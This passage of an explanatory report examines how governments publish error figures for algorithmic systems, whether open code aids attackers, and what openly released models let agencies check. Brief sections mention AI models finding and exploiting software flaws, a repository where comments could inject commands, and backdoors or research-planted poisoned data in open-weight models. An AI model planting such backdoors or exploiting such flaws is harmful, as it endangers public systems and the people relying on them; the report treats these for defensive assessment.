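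| Errors after an officer's check | 20 of 3,960 honest claims wrongly upheld as fraud, 0.5% (0.3% to 0.8%); 11 of 40 frauds missed, 28% (16% to 43%) |
| Expiry | June 2027, or any earlier change to the model, the threshold or the benefit rules |

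## What error figures do governments publish, and what have they shown?

Governments rarely publish anything as complete as the statement just described. Most publish registers, which list the systems in use but usually include little about how often those systems are wrong. Detailed error figures exist for only a few systems, mostly for facial recognition.

### What the registers contain

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for describing an algorithmic tool and a website for publishing the record. The standard became mandatory for central government departments and their associated public bodies in 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, counted 125 published records in spring 2026. The template covers a model's performance, but a department can describe it without giving a rate.

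The American and Dutch registers are larger. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI at the end of 2024, and the Dutch national algorithm register had about a thousand entries in 2025. These counts are a poor measure of which government is more open, because the registers cover different things. The American one, for example, includes projects still in development. Nobody appears to have counted how many entries in any of the three registers state an error rate.

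Auditors have checked whether the entries exist and are complete. In 2026, Congress's audit office, GAO, examined the AI inventory of the US tax agency, the IRS. More than a quarter of the entries lacked an explanation of how the system would benefit the agency. The inventory also omitted several AI tools that the IRS had contracted for to help build criminal cases, although an error in such a tool could do far more damage than one in an office assistant.

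The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*. Officials told GAO they could not determine why, because the responsible staff had changed and records were lacking. The agency's first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. The problem predates the current rules. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study which found that nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish a required inventory even though they demonstrably used machine learning.

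Australia requires agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI instead of an entry for each system. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that researchers found many of these statements hard to find or uninformative a year after they became mandatory.

An agency also can't publish an error figure if its contract never required the supplier to provide one. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Only 5.3% of their provisions dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability, while 77% were boilerplate. Some contracts last a decade or more.

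### Why facial recognition is the best measured

Facial recognition is easier to test than systems that assess benefit claims. A tester who photographs a volunteer knows who is in the picture, whereas the label on a benefit claim is an investigator's opinion, which may be wrong. Facial recognition systems also do much the same job everywhere, so one laboratory can compare many products.

NIST has published error rates for face recognition software for years. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against millions of government photographs that the developers never see. It adds new results as developers submit new versions. In 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers. When the task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, false positive rates were often 10 to 100 times higher for some ethnic groups than for others. The gap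 varied greatly between products, and some of the most accurate showed little or none.

These results help a government choose what to buy, but they describe the version the developer submitted, which may not be the version in use. British police were using version 5.5 of software from the German company Cognitec when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said its later upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias.

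### How the British police database was tested

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people, taken when police detained them. Police search it around 25,000 times a month to identify unknown people in pictures from sources such as CCTV and doorbell cameras, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute.

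The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test in which the laboratory searched for photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, among about 180,000 real custody photographs. The custody photographs were divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own photograph was in the collection, so the software should have found it. In another 3,914 the volunteer's photograph was not there, so any match above the threshold was a false positive.

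The software gives each possible match a similarity score and returns those above the threshold. With no threshold at all, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The false positives depended heavily on the threshold and on who was in the picture. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found the right person in 91.9% of the searches where that was possible, and the false positive rate rounded to zero for every group. Lower thresholds found more of the right people but also returned more of the wrong ones:

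| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | Black women | Asian women | White women | Black men | Asian men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 20.9% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 48.0% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 38.6% | 8.4% |

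At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women who were not in the collection returned somebody else about 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% for White women. The average for all Black people, 5.5%, partly hides the high rate for Black women because the rate for Black men was only 0.4%.

The figure of 9.9% comes from 60 women. Each was photographed several times, so their roughly 590 searches provide only about as much information as 130 independent ones. NPL gives the figure a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 5% and 15%. The ratio between groups is even less certain, because the rate for White people at this threshold, 0.04%, probably reflects a single false match. The difference between the groups is still far too large to be due to chance.

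NPL points out that a false match harms somebody already in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the picture being searched for. It calculated that if the people in these pictures followed arrest figures, Black women would be in about 1% of the pictures but would make up 9% of the wrongly returned top candidates at a threshold of 0.7. NPL also notes that the choice of pictures can affect the balance between groups more than the algorithm does.

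Real searches are probably less accurate than those in the test. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much CCTV footage. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test collection, so each search has many more chances of a false match at the same threshold.

#### The missing threshold

The Home Office did not publish the threshold that police use and refused to give it to reporters, so outsiders cannot tell which row of NPL's table applies to real searches. The department's summary says that "at the operational setting" the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In NPL's table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the false positive rate is at least 2.7% overall and 9.9% for Black women. The summary says of the same results that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups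 "in a limited set of circumstances".

#### What the Home Office and the police did

NPL shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, and the final report arrived in April 2025, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). The public saw the report on 4 December 2025, about 20 months after the Home Office saw the first findings. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard only the week before, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. The Home Office released the results together with a consultation on using facial recognition more widely (Biometric Update, *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*).

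The unpublished figures changed a decision only briefly. Internal police documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*) show that police chiefs heard about the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from about 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500.

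Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct, so it is unclear whether the higher threshold did more harm than good. In NPL's test, moving from 0.8 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false positives and reduced the rate of correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points. Blurred pictures tend to score lower even when the match is right, so police may have lost more correct leads than the test suggests. Police could have found out by following up a sample of the leads that the higher threshold removed.

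Some evidence of the bias predates 2024. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men, as well as differences between ethnic groups.

After publication, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate and pointed to a replacement algorithm it had already bought from the French company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no mistakes on the same volunteers within a certain range of thresholds. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. The result within it is much better, but no errors among 60 Black women is still compatible with a false positive rate of between 0.5% and 5%, depending on how similar each woman's searches are. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this second test says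 the test results will inform the recommended settings, which police may change later. Jones told Parliament in March 2026 that a chief constable sets the current threshold for all forces and that the new service still needed operational testing.

The Home Office has consistently relied on human checks, in which a trained operator and an investigator must both review every possible match. The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that these checks sometimes fail. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before they acted on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic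 minorities.

Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these facial recognition searches by November 2025. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because a person who never learns that a face match made them a suspect wouldn't know to complain about it. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match, and Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, says police don't log their use of the searches.

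#### Live cameras

According to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026), the force paused its live facial recognition cameras, which scan passers-by, after receiving an unfavourable study from Cambridge. It was waiting for a second study, by NPL, which three months later found no statistically significant bias at the three thresholds it examined. The pause suggests that a force can act on an error figure before resolving every doubt about it. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on all forces to test routinely for bias.

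Error rates for live systems are also very small, because police usually divide the number of false alerts by the number of faces scanned. In a five-month trial in Western Australia, police scanned 1,380,882 faces and counted nine incorrect alerts, or about one for every 153,000 faces. Bot Mutiny reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated the rate. The rate also doesn't measure what share of the alerts were wrong.

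### Amsterdam measured first and stopped

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city had reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in June 2025, after the city gave them unusually full access to its work.

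The model, Smart Check, used 15 facts about each applicant and left out obvious ones such as nationality. Its designers chose a type of model whose scores staff could trace to individual facts. When they tested the first version on past cases, it still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. Leaving out nationality was not enough, because other facts can stand in for it and because the training labels came from investigators' judgments. The team then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, until the difference had largely gone.

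In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in a different direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the project after spending about half a million euros on it.

The fairness work had passed its test on old cases but failed on new ones. Among these examples, this is the strongest evidence for measuring a model's errors on live cases before relying on it. The failure doesn't prove that a fair welfare model is impossible, since a pilot of 1,600 applications leaves wide uncertainty about the results for each group. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had objected to the idea from the start, and more accurate figures might not have changed their minds.

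### Michigan measured afterwards

Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS in October 2013. The program followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. It looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when it found one. If the claimant didn't answer in time, MiDAS could declare fraud without staff reviewing the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

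The error rate became public because claimants appealed, lawyers sued the agency in federal court in 2015, and a member of Congress pressed for answers. The agency stopped making fully automatic decisions that year and then had staff reexamine old ones. In late 2016 it disclosed that 93% of the 22,427 automatic fraud findings it had reexamined were wrong.

A wider review in 2017 of all the fraud findings from the period showed that the agency had got 85% of 40,195 fully automatic findings wrong, and 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part, for a total of about 44,000 wrong accusations. Human involvement seems to have helped, although 44% is still a high error rate and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

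These percentages are the share of accusations that were wrong, not false positive rates. The false positive rate of MiDAS is unknown because nobody has reported how many honest claimants were not accused. The agency could still have discovered the failure easily by checking 20 randomly chosen accusations in the first month. If 93% of all accusations were wrong, that check would almost certainly have found more than a dozen errors.

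### Britain's welfare department publishes less

The Department for Work and Pensions has measured its models, but outsiders obtained the most informative results through freedom of information requests. One model picks out applications for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's fairness analysis of this model, dated February 2024. The analysis found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

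The department blacked out which groups fared worse, saying the details could help fraudsters. It saw no immediate concern about discrimination because staff make the final decision, but it had not analysed race, sex, religion or several other protected characteristics. Readers can therefore tell that there is a difference between groups, but not which groups it affects or how large it is, which is too little to support a legal challenge or provide reassurance.

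Big Brother Watch obtained more useful figures on housing benefit the same year. In a pilot, 64% of the claims that the department's system marked as high risk involved a wrong payment. Once the system was in use, the figure was between 34% and 37% in each of three years, so about two-thirds of the flagged claims were correct. More than 200,000 people went through a review that found nothing wrong. The pilot figure was far too optimistic, and the public learned of the gap only after several years.

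### When did a figure change a decision?

| Case | Who measured | When the figures became public | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police database search | NPL, for the Home Office | About 20 months after the first findings, with the system in use | Before publication, a higher threshold for about a month; afterwards, an inspection |
| Essex live cameras | Cambridge researchers and NPL | After the system was in use | Police paused the cameras |
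| Smart Check | The city, with reporters checking later | After the pilot | The city stopped the project before publication |
| MiDAS | The state agency | After tens of thousands of wrong accusations | The state had already ended automatic decisions; refunds followed |
| Housing benefit reviews | The department | After three years of use | No reported change |

The agencies acted most decisively on error figures they had before they depended on a system. Amsterdam had only a pilot at stake, while British police had come to rely on their searches and gave up a fairer setting when it produced fewer leads. Publication also mattered because it brought in people who had no stake in keeping the system. The police inspection began only after the Home Office published a result it had known about for more than a year. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use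 of biometrics* (2026) set out government plans for a new law and an independent oversight body.

These cases are few, and most became known because something had gone wrong. Agencies may have quietly fixed or abandoned other systems after seeing bad figures. Nobody has compared similar agencies that do and do not publish error figures, so the cases cannot show how much publication reduces errors.

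### Language models

Evidence on error rates is scarcest for language models, which many agencies now use every day. In its 2025 review of generative AI at selected federal agencies, GAO set out to describe the agencies' uses, expected benefits and difficulties, not to measure how often the systems are wrong.

Britain's Government Digital Service reported in January 2024 on an early trial of GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the government's website. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the service said that accuracy fell short of the standard required for the site and that the model had made up some answers. Users' ratings of usefulness are a poor substitute for an error rate, because a person asking about a benefit often can't tell that a confident answer is wrong.

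Journalists at The Markup tested New York City's chatbot for businesses and reported in March 2024 that it had told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal there. The city left the chatbot online and added warnings. The tests showed that the chatbot could give unlawful advice, but they can't establish how often ordinary users received it, because they produced only a few failures, which the reporters had been looking for.

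Letters from the drafting model are even harder to check from outside, because each goes to one person and staff may have edited it. A welfare adviser who finds an error in a letter cannot tell whether the model or an official made it. Only the agency has both the draft and the final letter, so only it can work out the error rates of the model and its staff.

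## Does publishing code make a public system safer or easier to attack?

Outsiders could check more for themselves if agencies published their source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read. Since 2017, British public bodies have generally had to publish the code they develop, according to Kobie (2026) in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*. They keep it in repositories, which store a program's files and their history online, often on the website GitHub.

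Most of this code has nothing to do with AI, but the fraud classifier depends on ordinary programs that receive claims, look up records and pass scores to officers. An attacker who broke into one of these programs could change a score without altering the model.

### Why publish?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a short secret that its users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Engineers apply this principle to software. Hundreds of staff and contractors may see a government system's design, so it could well leak, and a leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked password. An agency that expects to publish its code has to build a system that stays secure when attackers can read that code.

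Publishing code also lets outsiders find and report faults. *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), a statement from the campaign group Free Software Foundation Europe, argues that attackers can analyse a running service and its components even without the code. Law-abiding researchers usually need permission to probe a live service, so closing the code may hinder them more than it hinders criminals.

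Publishing code can also save an agency's own defenders time. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how British officials used AI to search government code for flaws. They could send published code to AI companies with little extra review because it had passed checks before publication.

### What does an attacker gain from the code?

Publishing the code lets an attacker trace how a service handles each request, look for one that skips a security check, and rehearse the attack on a private copy where the agency can't see it. Without the code, the attacker has to send inputs to the service and study the responses. Finding a flaw by reading the code used to take an expert days, which gave obscure government programs some protection.

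AI has removed much of that protection. In April 2026, according to Computer Weekly, the British minister Liz Kendall warned that AI models were becoming capable of "finding weaknesses in software, writing the code to exploit them", at a speed impossible a year earlier. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test such skills. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports signs that attackers may have used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions in late November, but does not link the attack to published code.

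Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should not rely on secrecy. Keeping the code secret may still make a system with undiscovered mistakes safer, because an attacker needs to find only one serious flaw, while the agency has to fix them all.

An invented example shows when secrecy helps. Suppose an update to the benefits agency's website introduces a flaw. Attackers who can read the code find it after two days, and attackers who can only probe the website find it after 20. The length of time they can exploit it depends on when the agency fixes it:

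| Agency fixes the flaw on | Days exposed if the code is public | Days exposed if the code is private |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Day 60 | 58 | 40 |

Secrecy doesn't help an agency that fixes the flaw within a day, but it helps a great deal if the fix takes ten days. Publication, however, can lead to an earlier fix. Suppose an outsider reads the public code and reports the flaw, so the agency fixes it on day 15 instead of day 60. The Exposure then lasts 13 days, compared with 40 if the code had stayed private. The argument is largely about whether earlier fixes outweigh the benefit of secrecy, and that depends on the agency.

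### NHS England closes its repositories

In early May 2026, NHS England, which leads England's health service, issued an internal instruction known as SDLC-8. It required teams to make public repositories private unless they obtained an explicit exception. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reports that NHS England presented this as a temporary measure to stop automated systems from scanning public code for vulnerabilities.

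The instruction came after NHS England received reports of vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing, according to *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a highly critical guest post published by the Open Source Security Foundation. In that project, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive work. An organisation that has just learned of more flaws than it can quickly fix has a reasonable case for hiding its code while it works through them. But NHS England published no analysis of who might attack or how much the closures would hinder them.

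By 17 May, estimates of how many repositories NHS England had closed ranged from nearly 200 to over 850, as OpenSSF notes, and independent researchers had already archived the affected code. Those copies made the closures less effective, but the closures could still hide code written later, along with any flaws in it.

By late November there was no sign that NHS England had reversed the policy. By Näder's count, at least 152 repositories belonging to four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from their public addresses since the start of September. About a third of these organisations' repositories had disappeared since May. Näder works for the FSFE, which campaigns for public code, and the count may include some that staff moved or deleted for other reasons.

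The missing repositories include code for vaccination and screening services, where a break-in could do real harm, and analytical code used to produce health statistics. Attackers probably can't reach most of the analytical code through a public website, so closing it adds little security but stops outsiders from checking how NHS England calculated its figures.

### The government's guidance

On 14 May, within days of the first reports about the NHS, the Government Digital Service published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The guidance does not name NHS England, but it discusses organisations that close repositories because of AI. It makes four recommendations:

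- Meet a minimum standard for publicly accessible systems.
- Keep code open by default.
- Justify each exception in writing and review it periodically.
- Fix flaws faster, because attackers will exploit them sooner.

Under the minimum standard, each repository needs a named owner, a maintenance plan and a monitored address for vulnerability reports. The system must have a secure design, and automated tools must scan it for known flaws and out-of-date components. The team needs deadlines for fixing serious vulnerabilities and evidence that it meets them. It must keep passwords and sensitive operational details out of the code, and archive any repository it no longer maintains.

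Under the guidance, a team that falls short of the standard has to fix the problem or retire the system, because secrecy is not an acceptable substitute for maintenance. Once the system meets the standard, the team can close code if publishing it would create a "specific, credible route to harm". It must first write a short threat model stating who the attacker is, what publication would add, and how harm could realistically follow. Under the NHS instruction, by contrast, teams needed an exception to keep their code open.

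According to the guidance, source code can help attackers by reducing uncertainty and speeding up their analysis, and this advantage may grow with AI. The guidance describes the advantage as usually small compared with the danger from unpatched flaws and slow repairs. It bases its view of the main risks on "user research" and gives no measurements, so readers can't tell how small the advantage is.

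The advice to repair or retire weak systems is sound but hard to follow quickly. A health service can't switch off a vaccination system just because its code has no owner, and hiring people to maintain it takes months. Keeping such a system's code private for a short period, with a published end date, would be easier to defend than doing so with no end date. The guidance also has limited force because, as OpenSSF points out, the Government Digital Service's standards are enforced inconsistently and NHS England has considerable independence.

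### What have searches of government code found?

In 2026, Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security company ControlPlane used Anthropic's Claude Opus and Sonnet models to scan 349 public codebases from 33 British public bodies. He found problems in two-thirds of them, as Kobie reported in November. More than 100 of the flaws were serious, according to *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026).

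The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England, left a working login credential in its public code for 18 months. The credential gave access to all of the inspectorate's SharePoint sites, where staff store and share documents.

Both sides can use this case. An outsider found the credential because the code was public, but it had been there for 18 months, and a criminal could have found it first. Publication also exposed the credential, which only people with access could have seen in a private repository. The inspectorate had to cancel the credential, because closing the repository after the leak would not have stopped anyone who had already copied it from using it.

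In the first pilot of the government's own trial, teams from nine government organisations spent a month searching public repositories with AI models. They reported 407 findings, including flaws that could let an attacker bypass a login or run commands on a government system. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre put the cost of using the models at £13,000, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. Some of the flaws were already known, and other safeguards limited the danger from them. Even so, the trial is good evidence that searching public code has become cheap for attackers as well as defenders.

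One flaw was in how the repository for an important digital service ran automated tasks. The tasks started when somebody commented on a proposed change to the code, and an outsider could write a comment containing commands that the system would run. An attacker might have used this to steal access keys and alter the code. Making the repository private would have blocked this route, but so would publishing a read-only copy and keeping the working repository private.

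On 12 October the AI minister told Parliament that two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories across 18 departments (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A Cabinet Office press release issued the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), called them "potential" vulnerabilities. In December, Chapman reported that departments had fixed all the critical flaws, that the government would spend £24 million on expanding the work, and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited any of the vulnerabilities. A careful intruder may leave no evidence, however. The government has not published how many of the 1,352 were serious.

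Neither search shows whether open code is safer than closed code. ControlPlane examined only public code. The government planned to include closed code in its second phase, but its published totals do not separate open from closed code. Even separate totals could mislead, because departments may keep their oldest or most sensitive systems closed. A fair comparison would follow similar open and closed systems and record when attackers and defenders found each flaw and how long it took to fix.

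The searches do show that an agency should scan its code with AI before publishing it and keep scanning afterwards, which depends on access to good models. In June, Muncaster (2026) noted in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* that it was unclear how the new American export controls on Anthropic's strongest models would affect the British work. Those controls lasted less than three weeks, but a defender who relies on another country's models can lose access to them at short notice.

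### When can people game a published rule?

Publishing an agency's decision rules creates a different problem. A fraudster who learns what the fraud classifier looks for can adjust a claim to score below the 0.8 threshold. This is called gaming, and it does not depend on a software flaw that the agency could patch. The classifier's code alone would help a fraudster little, because the classifier's behaviour depends on its weights, and publishing the weights carries its own risks.

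Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, in the law article *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), argue that governments and companies exaggerate the danger of gaming. They ask how closely an input is tied to what the decision-maker really wants to know, how easily people can change it, and whether changing it would lead to a wrong decision. In a fraud check, publication helps cheats only if they can change the input cheaply and the change is not itself evidence of honesty. Some invented inputs show the difference:

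| Input that raises the fraud score | Can a fraudster change it cheaply? | Would the change be evidence of honesty? | Does publication help the fraudster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim arrived at 3 a.m. | Yes, by sending it at noon | No | Yes |
| Declared earnings are lower than the employer's records show | Yes, by declaring the true amount | Yes | No, because the fraudster has to stop cheating |
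| The claimant is under 25 | No, if the agency checks dates of birth | No | No |
| The claim lacks a rental contract | Yes, if forgery is easy | Only if the agency checks with the landlord | Only if the agency does not check |

The risk also depends on how much the agency publishes. A fraudster who knows only that the classifier considers the time of a claim can't tell how much changing the time would lower the score. With the weights and the threshold, the fraudster could calculate the easiest way to change a claim so that it avoids a check.

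Honest people can also respond to a published rule. The classifier described earlier catches 900 of 1,000 frauds and wrongly flags 4,950 honest claims, so its precision is about 15%. If publication lets half of the detected fraudsters escape, the classifier catches only 450 and its precision falls to about 8%. But if 3,000 of the wrongly flagged claimants also learn to attach a rental contract and so avoid the flag, only 1,950 honest claims are wrongly flagged and precision rises to about 19%. In that case, publication means the agency misses 450 more frauds but checks 3,000 fewer honest claims, and a decision to publish has to weigh both effects.

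The same test applies to the Department for Work and Pensions, which blacked out the group results for its benefit advances model to avoid helping fraudsters. That is a weak reason for hiding results by age, because claimants can't change their age and the department can verify it, but a better one for hiding results by marital status, because a couple can pretend to live apart.

Secrecy may also fail to stop the people it is meant to stop. An organised gang can submit many claims, vary the details and learn from which ones the agency checks, while an honest claimant usually has only one claim to learn from.

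### What French law discloses

French public bodies have a general legal duty to disclose their algorithms, based largely on the 2016 Digital Republic Act. The law treats source code as an administrative document that anyone can request. Public bodies with at least 50 staff must also publish the rules of the main algorithms they use to make decisions about individuals.

The agency must also tell anyone affected by such a decision that it used an algorithm. If the person asks, the agency must explain how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where the data came from, and how it weighted the factors in their case. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

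The law has an exception for disclosures that would endanger the security of government computer systems, for instance by helping hackers. A second exception, for disclosures that would hamper the detection and prevention of offences, covers the risk of people gaming the system. In practice, code is easiest to disclose when gaming is a minor concern. For example, the French tax authority released the code of its income tax calculator in 2016, when the tax rules in it were already public law. A benefits agency can use the second exception to withhold the code of a fraud classifier, although a wrongly flagged claimant may need an explanation more than a taxpayer does.

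France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, withheld the code of the model it was using to choose claimants for checks, arguing that fraudsters could exploit it. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained two older versions and published its analysis in 2023. Having a low income, being unemployed and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised a claimant's score. Few people could easily change these circumstances, and claimants who declared a higher income to lower their score would generally have received less money.

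## Does an openly released model give a government more assurance?

Some developers publish their AI models as well as their code, to different degrees. The developer of a closed model, such as the rented drafting model, keeps the weights, training code and data private. An open-weight model has public weights, but its training code and data stay private. With a fully open model, all of these are public. Each degree of release lets an agency check more:

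| | Closed model, rented | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data claim | Supplier's description | Developer's description | Anyone can search the data and repeat parts of the training |
| Running-model claim | Agency compares answers over time | Agency hashes the copy it runs | Agency hashes the copy it runs |
| Error claim | Tests within the limits of the contract | Unlimited tests on a fixed version | Unlimited tests, with a search for test questions in the training data |

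### What public weights add

Suppose the benefits agency replaced the drafting model with an open-weight one. It would download the weights, record their hash and run the model on its own servers. The developer could no longer change or withdraw that copy, and the agency could keep an old version for as long as it might be needed for an appeal. The agency could run 10,000 test letters overnight without asking permission, and repeat the test a year later on the same weights.

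Public weights help even when a company hosts the model, because the agency can compare the company's answers with those from its own copy.

But the hash shows only that the agency has the file the developer published. If the developer trained a backdoor into the model, every copy contains it. Backdoor detectors are still unreliable on large language models. The agency also takes over work that a supplier would otherwise do, such as running safety filters and deciding when to install a new version.

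### What public data and code add

The Swiss language model Apertus is one of the largest fully open models. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team also published the training code, the tests, checkpoints saved during training, and scripts that rebuild the training data.

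*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes how the team filtered the model's training data, which contains 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell automated programs which pages to avoid. In January 2025, the team read these files for the sites that supplied the most text. If an owner had blocked AI crawlers by then, the team removed the site's pages, including those collected years earlier. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. If a site had no robots.txt file, the team treated its text as usable.

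Software replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, but it did not search for names or home addresses. Classifiers for nine languages scored web pages for toxicity, and the team dropped the most toxic 5% in each language. The training procedure also ignored about 2% of the tokens when adjusting the weights, to keep the model from memorizing long passages word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this worked even for passages the model had seen 128 times.

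The team also planted a small number of poisoned examples in the data for research and published them. An agency considering Apertus can test how the model reacts to them. If a closed developer ran the same experiment, its customers might never know. The agency could also search the data for its own test letters, to check whether the model was trained on them, or for benefit rules that are no longer in force.

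Publishing a dataset does not prove that the developer trained the model on it and on nothing else. The most direct check is to repeat the training. According to swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model*, training the Swiss model took three months on more than 4,000 graphics processors, or roughly 8.6 million processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, repeating it would cost about $17 million, and the resulting weights still wouldn't exactly match the released ones.

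The public checkpoints allow a cheaper check, in which an auditor repeats only the training between two of them. Repeating 1% of the run would cost about $170,000. The auditor could also run Choi and colleagues' memorisation test without asking the developer for any secrets, although the test can miss a modest amount of undeclared data.

An agency has to check the openness of each version of a model separately. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, continues the training of the first version with 2 trillion more tokens for the larger model and 4 trillion for the smaller, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. At release, the team had not yet published the new checkpoints or details of the training process. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* scores the new version's training data summary 54% for transparency, down from 93% for the first version's. The new summary mentions web crawlers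 without explaining how the team used them, though AIAL found the rest largely up to the earlier standard.

### How good is Apertus, and who uses it?

The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how a local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model for the canton, which runs it in its own data centre. On Artificialy's translation test, fine-tuning raised the model's score from 90% to 94%. Meta's Llama Scout, an open-weight model, scored 91.4%, apparently without fine-tuning. About 100 employees were to try the tool first. ti&m, a Swiss software company, reports that the canton now uses Apertus in production and that Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court is running a pilot.

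Ticino's earlier tool used Mixtral, whose weights are public but whose full training data is not. Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the canton's computer centre, said full openness was an important reason for switching to Apertus, and described the Apertus data as "released for AI training". The published record doesn't quite support that description, because the Apertus team removed text from owners who had objected but kept text from owners who had said nothing. Outsiders can check this for Apertus but not for Mixtral. The public record also covers only the base model, so the canton needs Artificialy's record of the fine-tuning examples.

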